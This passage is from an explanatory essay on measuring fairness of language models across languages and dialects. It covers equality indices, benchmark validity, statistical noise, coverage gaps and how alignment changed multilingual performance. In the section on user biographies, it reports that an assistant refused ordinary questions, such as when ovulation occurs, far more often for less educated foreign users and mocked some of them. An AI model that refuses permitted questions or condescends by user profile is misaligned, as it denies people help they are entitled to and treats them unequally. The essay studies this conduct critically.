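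*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes pursuing equality while guaranteeing each group a baseline, so that nobody can lose by it. How much the guarantee protects people depends on the baseline. If the baseline is base Mistral's 8 per cent, a model that scored 10 per cent in every dialect would meet the guarantee and be perfectly equal, so the rule would prefer it to OpenChat. To avoid this, the baseline has to be the best score that each group already has.

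Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace parity with minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach at least a chosen rate. This is close to sufficiency. Making a well-served group worse off doesn't in itself help meet such a constraint, so the only reason to do it is to free something that another group needs. They tested this on a standard dataset where the original model made favourable decisions less often for women than for men. As they raised the minimum, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. Overall accuracy was lower than ordinary parity methods achieve for the same gap between the groups' rates.

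### Indices that put the rules into numbers

The global utility index comes from Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*. It is an average of performance over languages:

M = Σ d_l × u_l, where d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n^τ

Here u_l is the technology's utility in language l, which is the technology's score divided by the best possible score. The weight d_l represents demand and depends on the number of speakers, n_l. The exponent τ (tau) controls how much that number matters. When τ is 1, each language counts in proportion to its speakers, and when τ is 0, every language counts the same.

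In a hypothetical case, one language has 900 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, and another has 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.1.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the larger language | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| M | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Depending on τ, the same technology looks excellent or mediocre, and a different improvement adds more to M. With τ at 1, raising the larger language from 0.90 to 0.91 adds eleven times as much to M as raising the smaller one from 0.1 to 0.9. With τ at 0, the improvement in the smaller language adds eighty times as much as the one in the larger language, but each speaker of the smaller language then counts as much as 900 speakers of the larger one.

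The choice of weights also changes real priorities. When Blasi and colleagues weighted languages by number of speakers, the most valuable improvements were in languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. An intermediate τ favoured large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Moving further towards equal weights favoured small communities' languages, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

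*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applied the index to systems submitted to a public leaderboard. For finding names of people and places in text, M was 0.4489 with speakers counted equally and 0.0067 with languages counted equally. The systems covered 60 of the 6,671 languages in the average, and every language without data scored zero. To rank the most underserved languages, Song and colleagues set τ to 0.4, a compromise between counting speakers equally and counting languages equally.

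M is an average at every setting of τ, so changing τ does not trade total benefit against equality. In the invented pair, with τ at 0, raising the larger language to 1.0 and lowering the smaller one to 0 would leave M at 0.50. τ only determines whether each speaker or each language counts equally, a question that *UniMax* (2023), a study of how to divide training data among languages, leaves open. Blasi and colleagues also warn that a score is an imperfect measure of benefit. A translation system that improves from 30 to 50 per cent accuracy may still be useless to a doctor, while the next 20 points may make it safe to use with supervision.

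An average can also rise when only the best-served languages improve. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) describe this as making the "rich richer" in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, so they add the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average absolute difference between the scores of all pairs of groups, counting each pair in both orders and each group with itself, divided by twice the average score.

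OpenChat's three scores differ from one another by 7.6, 8.4 and 16.0 points. Counting each difference twice gives a total of 64, and dividing by the nine possible pairs gives an average difference of 7.1. The Gini coefficient is this average difference divided by twice the average score of 36.2, or about 0.10. For base Mistral, it is close to zero.

Khanuja and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient for its mathematical properties. It falls when a high-scoring language loses points and a low-scoring one gains them, and it stays the same if every score doubles. It also falls if every language gains the same number of points. If OpenChat gained 20 points in every dialect, its gap would stay at 16 points, but its Gini coefficient would fall from 0.10 to 0.06.

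These properties also create problems. Suppose that an assistant answers 99 per cent of questions correctly in one language and 90 per cent in another. The Gini coefficient of the correct answers is 0.02, which suggests near equality. The Gini coefficient of the errors is 0.41, because speakers of the second language get ten times as many wrong answers. For medical questions, the coefficient for errors seems more informative. The coefficient's largest possible value also depends on the number of groups. With three dialects it is 0.67, so OpenChat's 0.10 isn't comparable with the 0.99 that Song and colleagues found across 6,671 languages.

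A stricter definition of equality requires a model to perform identically in every language, with zero variance. Rust and Søgaard (2023) use this definition, which they credit to Choudhury and Deshpande, in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*. They point out that a model with random output satisfies it trivially. This is an extreme case of levelling down, and a good reason to always report the scores themselves alongside any measure of equality.

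The natural index for maximin is the lowest score of any group. It is easy to understand and can't improve through levelling down. But with thousands of languages, the lowest score is usually zero, and it stays there however many other languages improve. A single unusual group can also determine the result. Hertweck and colleagues suggest using the average of the worst-off 5 per cent of individuals, which is less sensitive to one extreme case.

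### What the rules imply for the three dialects

These are the results for Mistral and its two fine-tuned versions, with base scores of 8 per cent in each dialect. The thresholds of 25 and 40 per cent are arbitrary.

| Rule | Measure | Base Mistral | Mistral SFT | OpenChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Gap in points | about 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Strict equality | Gini coefficient | about 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
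| Maximin | Lowest score | 8% | 23% | 28% |
| Sufficiency | Dialects above 25% | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sufficiency | Dialects above 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total benefit | Average score | 8% | 30% | 36% |

Only a strict egalitarian would prefer base Mistral to OpenChat. Every dialect gained, so anyone who cares about the total benefit, the worst-off group or people in general would choose OpenChat. The average rises by at least 20 points no matter how many people speak each dialect.

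The two measures of equality rank the fine-tuned versions differently. Mistral SFT has the smaller gap, but OpenChat has the slightly lower Gini coefficient because its gap is smaller in proportion to its scores. A researcher could make either version look fairer by reporting only one measure. OpenChat is better in all three dialects, so the choice is easy here, but it would not be if OpenChat were worse in one of them.

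The verdict under sufficiency is the least stable, because it changes with the threshold. At 25 per cent, OpenChat serves all three groups well enough, and the 16-point gap doesn't matter. At 40 per cent, it serves only the Americans well enough. The human players won all of these games, so if the threshold were near human performance, OpenChat would fall short in all three dialects, and the main complaint would be its low scores rather than the gap.

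Maximin favours OpenChat over the other two models, but this doesn't make OpenChat fair. Hertweck and colleagues explain that equality and sufficiency can be checked from the scores alone, while maximin requires a comparison with whatever else the developer could have done. If adding Indian English conversations to the training data would have raised the lowest score to 35 per cent, OpenChat fails maximin. Ryan and colleagues couldn't test this, because they used models that others had already trained. The training didn't harm Indian speakers, at least where they aren't competing with Americans, but the most serious complaint they could make is probably that a different choice of data might have helped them more.

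The results date from 2024, and the models were small even then. They don't show that alignment always favours Americans. In an appendix, Ryan and colleagues report that fine-tuning Yi, a model from a Chinese company, added 7.4 points for Indian English, 4.0 for American English and 2.4 for Nigerian English. Another Chinese model, Qwen, did best in American English after alignment, once the researchers had given it enough room to finish its answers.

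The closest later parallel is *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), which compares American and British English. Nayeem and Rafiei counted 1,813 pairs of matching words and spellings in 21 public post-training datasets. American forms were more common in all 21 and made up 76 per cent of the total. They were also more common in all six pre-training collections checked, so post-training data isn't the only source of the imbalance. British forms were also less predictable than American ones for all ten models tested. The parallel is limited because predictability doesn't measure how well a model helps people, and because British English has far more prestige than Nigerian English.

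Newer models may have much smaller gaps in the quality of their answers. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) used grammatical rules to rewrite three sets of test questions in several dialects and gave them to three models. Accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 points lower in Indian English than in standard American English in eight of nine comparisons, and slightly higher in the ninth. On the easiest set, all three models answered more than 92 per cent of the Indian English questions correctly, less than 2 points below their scores in standard American English. A strict egalitarian would still object to that difference, but most people who care about sufficiency would not. But rewritten test questions are easier to follow than two people talking over a game. The study also tested only finished models, so the effect of alignment remains unknown.

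## Choosing the groups and telling a real gap from noise

Every rule for judging an unequal distribution starts from a list of groups and a score for each. The choice of groups can change the conclusion, because an assistant may look fair when countries are compared but unfair when languages are. The scores may also measure something other than how much the assistant helps, and chance alone can produce a 12-point gap between the highest and lowest scores among twenty equally well-served languages.

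### Language, country, dialect, income and culture

Most studies compare languages because test sets are usually organized by language, but people who share a language don't always get the same service. Blasi and colleagues found that question answering served Swahili speakers on the Tanzanian coast about 10 per cent worse than those in Kenya, a gap that a single score for Swahili would hide. They also found that performance differed little among spoken varieties of Arabic but was worse for all of them than for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that few people use at home. A test in the formal variety would therefore overstate how well the technology serves most Arabic speakers. The questions were spoken, so some of these differences may come from speech recognition, and the systems tested were older than today's assistants.

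National averages hide how well an assistant serves minorities. Suppose an assistant answers 90 per cent of questions correctly in a country's main language and 50 per cent in a minority language that a tenth of the population uses. The national average is 86 per cent. If a neighbouring country has one language and a score of 80 per cent, the first country looks better served, although its minority-language speakers get the worst service in either country.

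Income can also separate speakers of the same dialect, who may use different models because only some of them can afford a subscription. Money also affects which languages researchers study. Blasi and colleagues found that the size of the economy behind a language predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

Culture is also distinct from language. An assistant may write fluent Tagalog but know little about getting reproductive healthcare in the Philippines. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that testing a language in the abstract is not enough.

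Which grouping makes sense depends on what might be going wrong. Researchers might compare dialects if a model could be misreading people's wording, or countries if it could be giving wrong legal advice. They can also combine characteristics. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, asked people to fill in a missing word in sentences in English, French, German and Spanish, then checked whether language models chose the same words. They divided the participants by gender and by whether they were native speakers. In German, the first guess of one older model, XLM-R, matched the answers of native-speaking women 24 per cent of the time and those of non-native women 13 per cent of the time. In Spanish, the rates for all four groups were between 13 and 16 per cent.

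Finer groups like these can reveal differences between people that an average for a whole language hides. But each group in the experiment had only about 15 members, and large gaps between groups that small can arise by chance.

### What a score stands for

Researchers cannot directly observe how much an assistant benefits someone, so they infer it from something they can count, such as correct answers. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call the quality being inferred a construct and argue that many harms from automated systems arise when the measurement does not match the construct. One of their examples is a type of model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The patients with the greatest needs were supposed to benefit most, but the models predicted costs rather than needs. Black patients had less access to care, so they had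 cost less than equally ill white patients. Only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black.

An imperfect measure can still compare groups accurately. If a test understates the help everybody gets by the same amount, the gap between groups is still right. But if the error differs between groups, the measured gap will be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites where both men and women exaggerated their height but men exaggerated more, so anyone who relied on the profiles would overestimate the difference between the sexes.

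Jacobs and Wallach ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed, and whether it is valid, meaning that it captures the construct. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the next year, which is hard to believe of a teacher with 26 years' experience. (Opinion surveys given to language models can be unreliable too, as a later section explains.)

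Construct validity has seven aspects in their account and is always a matter of degree. Four of them are especially useful for comparing languages:

- Content validity: the test covers everything that matters about the construct. A test of school subjects leaves out most of what people ask an assistant.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other trusted measures of the same thing, such as users' own judgements.
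- Discriminant validity: the scores don't pick up something else, such as the quality of a translation.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict related outcomes that the test did not include, such as whether users complete their tasks.

Evidence that benchmark results agree with human judgements (convergent validity) is mixed. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports correlations between the two of 0.70 to 0.85 for science and maths tests, but only 0.11 to 0.30 for traditional language tasks such as finding an answer in a passage. The correlation was 0.68 for tests adapted to local conditions and 0.47 for translated tests. A gap on a maths test is therefore better evidence about users' experience than a gap on a reading test, though neither test covers everything users want.

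### Knowledge tests that assume one culture

The best-known general-knowledge benchmark is MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its questions come from English-language sources and cover topics such as American history, law and accounting. Developers often translate it to compare how models perform in different languages, and *Inspect India Evals* (2026) uses a version in sixteen Indian languages.

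For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators label each of 2,850 questions from the MMLU benchmark. By majority vote, 792 of them, or 28 per cent, required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. The share was 68 per cent in the humanities and less than one in thirty in science, technology and maths. Of the culture labels, 86.5 per cent were Western, 4 per cent South Asian and 1.1 per cent African. Nearly three-quarters of the questions on Western culture concerned the United States.

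The culturally specific questions may not explain much of the measured gap between languages, however. Among low-resource languages, the standard deviation of scores, a measure of their spread, averaged 6.8 points on these questions and 6.4 on the rest. Singh and colleagues also compared the ranking of 14 models on each set of questions with their ranking on the full test. On average, 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally specific questions and 3.4 on the others. Some of that difference is to be expected, because the culturally specific set is much smaller and the other questions make up most of the full test.

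The test's omissions are probably a greater defect than its irrelevant questions. Someone in Lucknow is unlikely to need American accounting rules in Hindi, but removing those questions would not add any about Indian tax. Bhatia and colleagues make the same point about health. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a translated Western health test may never ask about it. A model could then score equally well in English and Hindi while failing at something many Hindi speakers need.

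Translation also introduces errors. Reviewers of Global MMLU edited 37 per cent of the machine-translated questions they checked. An uncorrected mistake makes a question harder in one language only, so the score partly reflects the quality of the translation. Test designers call this differential item functioning, which a later section discusses along with translated safety prompts. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) uses careful translations for tasks that mean the same in every language, as in maths and often in science, and leaves other abilities to tests that people localise or write from scratch.

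### Can models judge helpfulness in every language?

Multiple-choice tests can't measure how well a model writes a letter or explains something. Speakers of each language could grade these answers, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four model judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using translations that people had made and checked. The scores should have been the same in every language, but the judges scored Hindi and Hebrew highest and put Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom, 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on a five-point scale. The reward models generally gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web. If an assistant's Hindi answers were half a point worse than its French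 ones, scores from such a judge could show no gap.

The usual check on a judge tests whether it picks the better of two answers in the same language, so it doesn't detect a bias between languages. A judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer will still pass. One reward model picked the better answer 93 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian. With a single pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23 per cent of the English answers and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. Preference tuning relies on reward models, so this bias could affect training as well as testing.

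Judges can also be biased in the opposite direction, towards English. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), seven judges chose between two answers to translated MMLU questions. They were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When one answer was in English and the other in another language, most judges tended to choose the English one, whether or not it was correct. A researcher therefore can't correct for bias by subtracting a standard amount from the scores of low-resource languages.

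Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five LLM judges correct answers in up to 25 languages. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can be low even when verdicts nearly always match. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 per cent of the answers, yet its kappa was only 0.14. When nearly every verdict is "correct", chance alone produces about 95 per cent agreement, which leaves little room to do better than chance. Calculating back from kappa shows that the verdicts in any two languages matched about 96 per cent of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4o on maths questions gives about 80 per cent, meaning that a change of language changed the verdict on about one correct answer in five.

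These judges are old, but researchers still often use model judges without checking them properly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 multilingual research papers that use such judges and finds that eight never compared their judge with people or known correct answers. Three of the eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages. Another paper used a judge in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was least necessary. The review recommends having people grade at least a small sample in each language. In a fairness study, it is most important to check that sample for differences in the judge's errors between languages.

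### Why the largest gap is too large

Even a valid test gives only an estimate, because it uses a limited number of questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70 per cent in each of 20 languages and each language has its own 200 questions. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

If every language has a true score of 70 per cent, some will still score higher and others lower by chance. Subtracting the lowest score from the highest therefore compares the luckiest language with the unluckiest. For 20 independent scores, the expected gap is about 3.7 standard errors, or 12 points. The lowest score would average about 64 per cent, so a measure based only on the worst-off group would show a disadvantage where none exists.

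The expected gap grows with the number of languages and shrinks with the number of questions. These are the figures when true accuracy is 70 per cent everywhere:

| Languages compared | 200 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 12.1 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 16.2 points | 7.3 points |

A study can make the same model look less fair by including more languages. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six common ways of summarising gaps between groups, including the highest score minus the lowest, and finds that all of them overstate inequality. The error is largest when some groups are small. In one of the paper's examples, a developer would wrongly conclude that a model varied more by language than by age, just because there were more languages than age groups.

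Their correction uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

true variance ≈ variance of the measured scores − average squared standard error

If the 20 measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25. Subtracting the squared standard error of 10.5 leaves 14.5, so the true standard deviation is about 3.8 points. If the measured standard deviation were 3 points, the variance would be 9 and the subtraction would give a negative number. Lum and colleagues would then set the result to zero, meaning chance could explain all the variation.

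The correction estimates how much languages differ overall, but it doesn't identify which one the model actually serves worst. A simple check is to test the lowest-scoring language again with new questions. If bad luck caused the low score, the new score should be higher.

Researchers also need to know how uncertain the corrected figure is. They often use the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing new samples at random from their own data and recalculating the result. Each draw adds more chance variation, so they have to subtract nearly twice as much as in the simple correction. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 equally well-served groups of 50 people. Bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time never did, even with the simple correction, but they contained it 99.7 per cent of the time with the double correction.

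This correction can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from American census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the model clearly seemed to recognise high earners at different rates depending on their race and age. With it, they could no longer rule out equal rates. This doesn't prove the rates were equal, since the smallest groups contained too few people to tell.

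The German and Spanish results of Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard need the same caution. Each of their groups supplied roughly 150 answers. By a rough calculation, the scores of four groups with no real difference between them would still have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points by chance. For XLM-R, the standard deviation was 2.6 points in French, which looks like noise, and 4.4 in German, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

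### When every language gets the same questions

Many benchmarks use translations of one set of questions, so a model's scores in different languages are not independent. If the set happens to be hard, the model's scores will fall in every language and the gaps will stay much the same. Only chance variation that the languages don't share can create a false gap.

Let r be the correlation, across questions, between a model's results in two languages. If r is the same for every pair of languages, they share a fraction r of the chance variance, and only the remaining 1 − r contributes to gaps between them. The gap expected by chance is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r). In the example with 20 languages, it falls from 12.1 points to 8.6 if r is 0.5, and to 5.4 if r is 0.8.

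The simple correction now subtracts too much and can hide real inequality. Suppose the measured standard deviation is 3 points, so the variance is 9, and r is 0.8. Subtracting the full 10.5 suggests no inequality. The right amount is a fifth of that, 2.1, which leaves a true standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A researcher who uses the bootstrap should draw whole questions, keeping each question's answers in all languages together, to preserve the correlation. With only two languages, all the evidence about the gap comes from questions that the model gets right in one and wrong in the other.

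Asking the same questions in every language makes gaps easier to detect, but the questions are usually translations and may not suit every culture. Questions written separately in each place can fit local needs better, but then a low score in Yoruba could mean that the Yoruba test was harder. Using both kinds seems best, with local people also taking the local tests to show how difficult they are.

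### Languages nobody tests

If a language has no test, its gap can't be measured. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research India, mapped 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets, which together covered 219 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. It reports that 36 per cent of the 219 appear in only one dataset, although the count it gives, 48 languages, would be 22 per cent. Languages from Oceania and South America were almost absent.

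Coverage is also shallow. The ten languages with the most resources had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest typically had one to three, most often translation or classifying text. A good result in one of those 160 languages is weak evidence that an assistant can explain a contract in it. Safety tests were scarce everywhere and almost non-existent for low-resource languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages.

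Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56 per cent of the material was translated from English and 36 per cent originated in the language itself. The benchmarks with the most local content tended to cover the fewest languages. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks described the people who wrote or labelled the data.

Having only one dataset is especially risky if its questions were in the models' training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven recent models by comparing their results on original and reworded questions. They found them in 68 per cent of model-language combinations on an older paraphrasing test and 46 per cent on a maths test, but in fewer than 5 per cent on several newer tests. In a separate quiz, models had to pick the original wording of a question from a set of alternatives, and guessing would be right 20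 per cent of the time. On a maths test for African languages, they were right 46 per cent of the time in English and 15 per cent in the other languages. If models have memorised the English questions, the test will exaggerate the gap between English and the other languages. But both methods work less well in low-resource languages, so they may have missed leaks there.

Developers' own reports supply little of the missing data. Of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, eight reported no multilingual test, and only four reported safety results in more than one language. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies voluntarily committed to multilingual evaluation. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the commitment but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise.

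Researchers must also decide how to treat the missing languages. Leaving them out makes a model look fairer than it may be, while scoring them as zero, as *GlobalBench* does, treats a lack of evidence as total failure. It is more informative to publish the measured gap with the number of languages tested and the share of the world's people who speak them. The results should also include small groups with noisy scores, along with their wide margins of error, because dropping these groups would make them missing too.

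## Who gets more useful answers

Alignment training made the open models of 2023 and 2024 more useful in most of the languages tested, but worse at one task in Bengali. Gaps between languages were still large then. As of late 2026, the strongest models answer exam questions in Yoruba almost as well as in English. Equal scores don't guarantee equal benefit, because an assistant may still give worse answers to people whose English is weak, apply the wrong country's rules, or cost several times as much in one language as in another.

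### Nine languages before and after alignment

Besides dialects of English, Ryan and colleagues tested base and aligned models in nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. They used two tasks that each give the model a short passage and a question about it. In Belebele, the model chooses one of four answers to each of 900 questions, which are the same in every language apart from translation. In TyDiQA, the model sees one worked example and then has to copy the words in the passage that answer the question.

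Reading comprehension scores on Belebele improved in most languages after alignment, and none fell significantly. Tülu improved in all nine languages but gained most in English, so speakers of the other eight had a better model while falling further behind English speakers.

The results on TyDiQA were much less consistent:

| Assistant | Change in Bengali, in points | All nine languages | Fine-tuning data |
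|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | −12.7 | Worse in most | Not published |
| Zephyr | −9.7 | Significantly worse in six | 99.9% English |
| Tülu 2 | −8.2 | Better in six | 86.9% English |
| Starling | −0.8 | Better in most | Partly the same sources as Tülu |

All four assistants got worse at Bengali, although Starling's loss is small enough to be noise.

To find out why, Ryan and colleagues ran two language-identification programs on the messages in the fine-tuning data and kept only those on which both programs agreed. In Tülu's data, 13.1 per cent of the messages were not in English, and these were spread unevenly across languages. There were 33,091 messages in Spanish, 23,293 in Korean, 3,761 in Indonesian and 71 in Bengali, which is about one in every 18,600 of all Tülu's messages. UltraChat, the dataset used to fine-tune Zephyr, had four messages in Korean and none in Bengali.

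About 142,000 of Tülu's 173,000 non-English messages came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. A language's share of these messages therefore probably depended on how many of its speakers already used ChatGPT, which helped groups that had adopted chatbots early.

The training data explains the general pattern fairly well. Tülu's data was more multilingual than Zephyr's, and Tülu improved in more languages. Yi, whose developers fine-tuned it almost entirely on Chinese text, did not improve significantly in any of the nine languages. But these are finished models that differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Dhaliwal and colleagues chose the training languages themselves, so their experiments are better evidence that the mixture of languages matters.

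A lack of Bengali examples also can't be the whole explanation, because Tülu got better at Bengali reading comprehension with the same 71 messages. The results may differ because a model can choose a letter if it understands the passage, but it has to produce Bengali text to copy out an answer. Fine-tuning on English may have made it less likely to do that. Ryan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

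### Smaller gaps by 2026

Gaps between languages did not shrink steadily as models improved. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports results on school science questions in English and five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 80.3 per cent correctly in English and 27.3 per cent in Yoruba, which is about what guessing would give. GPT-4 improved in both languages, but more in English, so the gap grew from 53 to 58 points. GPT-4o scored 94.8 per cent in English and 65.8 per cent in Yoruba, which halved the gap to 29 points. The smaller GPT-4o mini was nearly as good as GPT-4o in English but 22 points worse in Yoruba.

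Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives more recent figures. It lists each current Claude model's Global MMLU score in 14 languages as a percentage of that model's English score. An older version, *Multilingual Support*, gave raw scores for the Claude 3.5 models, and Anthropic published percentages for the generation in between. Converting the raw scores to percentages of the English score makes the three generations roughly comparable.

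| Model | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba | Yoruba gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% | 43.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% | at most 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% | at most 13.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.4% | 91.1% | 79.7% | at most 20.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% | at most 6.4 |
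| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% | at most 1.5 |

The last column gives upper limits for the newer models because Anthropic reports their scores in other languages only as percentages of their English scores. For example, if a model's Yoruba score is 98.5 per cent of its English score, the gap is 1.5 per cent of the English score. The English score can't be more than 100, so the gap can't be more than 1.5 points.

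The gaps have narrowed a lot in absolute terms. Among the mid-priced Sonnet models, the gap with English fell from 31.6 points to 6.4 or less for Yoruba, and from 12.7 to 2.8 or less for Bengali. The older scores come from a different translation of the test, which may explain some of the change but probably not a drop of 25 points.

The gap of 1.5 points is small, but it may slightly understate the difference. Anthropic leaves out questions that a safety filter blocked or that the model did not answer, even though these are failures for users. They make up as much as 1.7 per cent of the questions behind a score. The gap also looks bigger when measured in errors. If Fable 5.2 scored 95 per cent in English, it would score about 93.6 per cent in Yoruba and make 28 per cent more mistakes.

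The test is also narrow. Its multiple-choice questions have the cultural slant described in the previous section, and they don't measure how well a model writes a letter in Yoruba. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still warns users that "output quality varies by language". Yoruba has the lowest score in the table, but most of the world's languages have less digital text than Yoruba and are not in the table.

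In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), every model tested did better in at least one other language than in English. Greek and Japanese consistently scored low, and the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages was wider among languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. But on Anthropic's test, Fable 5.2 does as well in Japanese as in German. How a language ranks can evidently depend a good deal on the model and the task.

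These figures don't isolate the effect of alignment training, because they all describe finished models. Developers have improved their pre-training and fine-tuning data and made models reason more before answering, and any of these changes could have helped performance in Yoruba.

### Worse answers to the same question

People who write in the same language can also get different answers to the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another described Alexei, who came from a Russian village, had little schooling and wrote in broken English. For comparison, the models also answered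 every question without a biography.

There were 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. In one experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied the user's education while keeping hobbies and other details the same, once for an American and once for an Iranian. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| User | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
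|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Of the three models, GPT-4 scored about the same whatever the user's biography. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography, including that of the educated American, so the drop may come from the extra text rather than from who the user is. Claude is the clearest case of unequal treatment. Its score fell by less than 4 points when the user was Iranian or had little education alone, but by 26 points when both were true.

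Claude also declined almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography and 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans. It would not tell one of these foreign users on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered correctly for everyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44 per cent of Claude's replies to less educated users, and in under 1 per cent of its replies to educated ones.

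Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves like this before asking a science question. But an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information about a user. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current assistants treat people.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that preference tuning is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage a model from answering someone it could mislead. They did not test base models, so this explanation is a guess. It seems most plausible for the refusals, since models mainly learn to decline questions in alignment training. The mockery could have another source, because some of Claude's replies copied the user's broken English,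 and a base model might well do the same when continuing a text in its existing style.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a newer study, is closer to how people really use assistants. It started from Chinese speakers' requests to chatbots for help with writing. A model translated each request into several English versions, ranging from very poor to excellent in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. 34 open models responded to 5,000 of these versions, and a model judge graded the responses from 1 to 5.

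Improving one aspect of the request by one level, out of four, raised the grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points, compared with about 0.21 for making the model ten times larger. The models rarely repeated users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but poorly organised requests got less well-organised responses. This is a problem for someone who wants help with an email precisely because they find it hard to organise one in English.

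The effect is modest, and some of it may have little to do with English. A request with a low level of content is vague, and a vague request from a native speaker would probably get a worse answer too. The judge's grades also correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two human raters.

### Fluent advice about the wrong country

A chatbot can give a fluent, detailed answer that is correct for other people but wrong for the user. During the 2026 tax season, Canadian accountants reportedly had to correct AI advice that applied American tax rules to their clients. Wang and Suresh (2026) mention this case in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* and examine how often models assume a country when the user hasn't named one.

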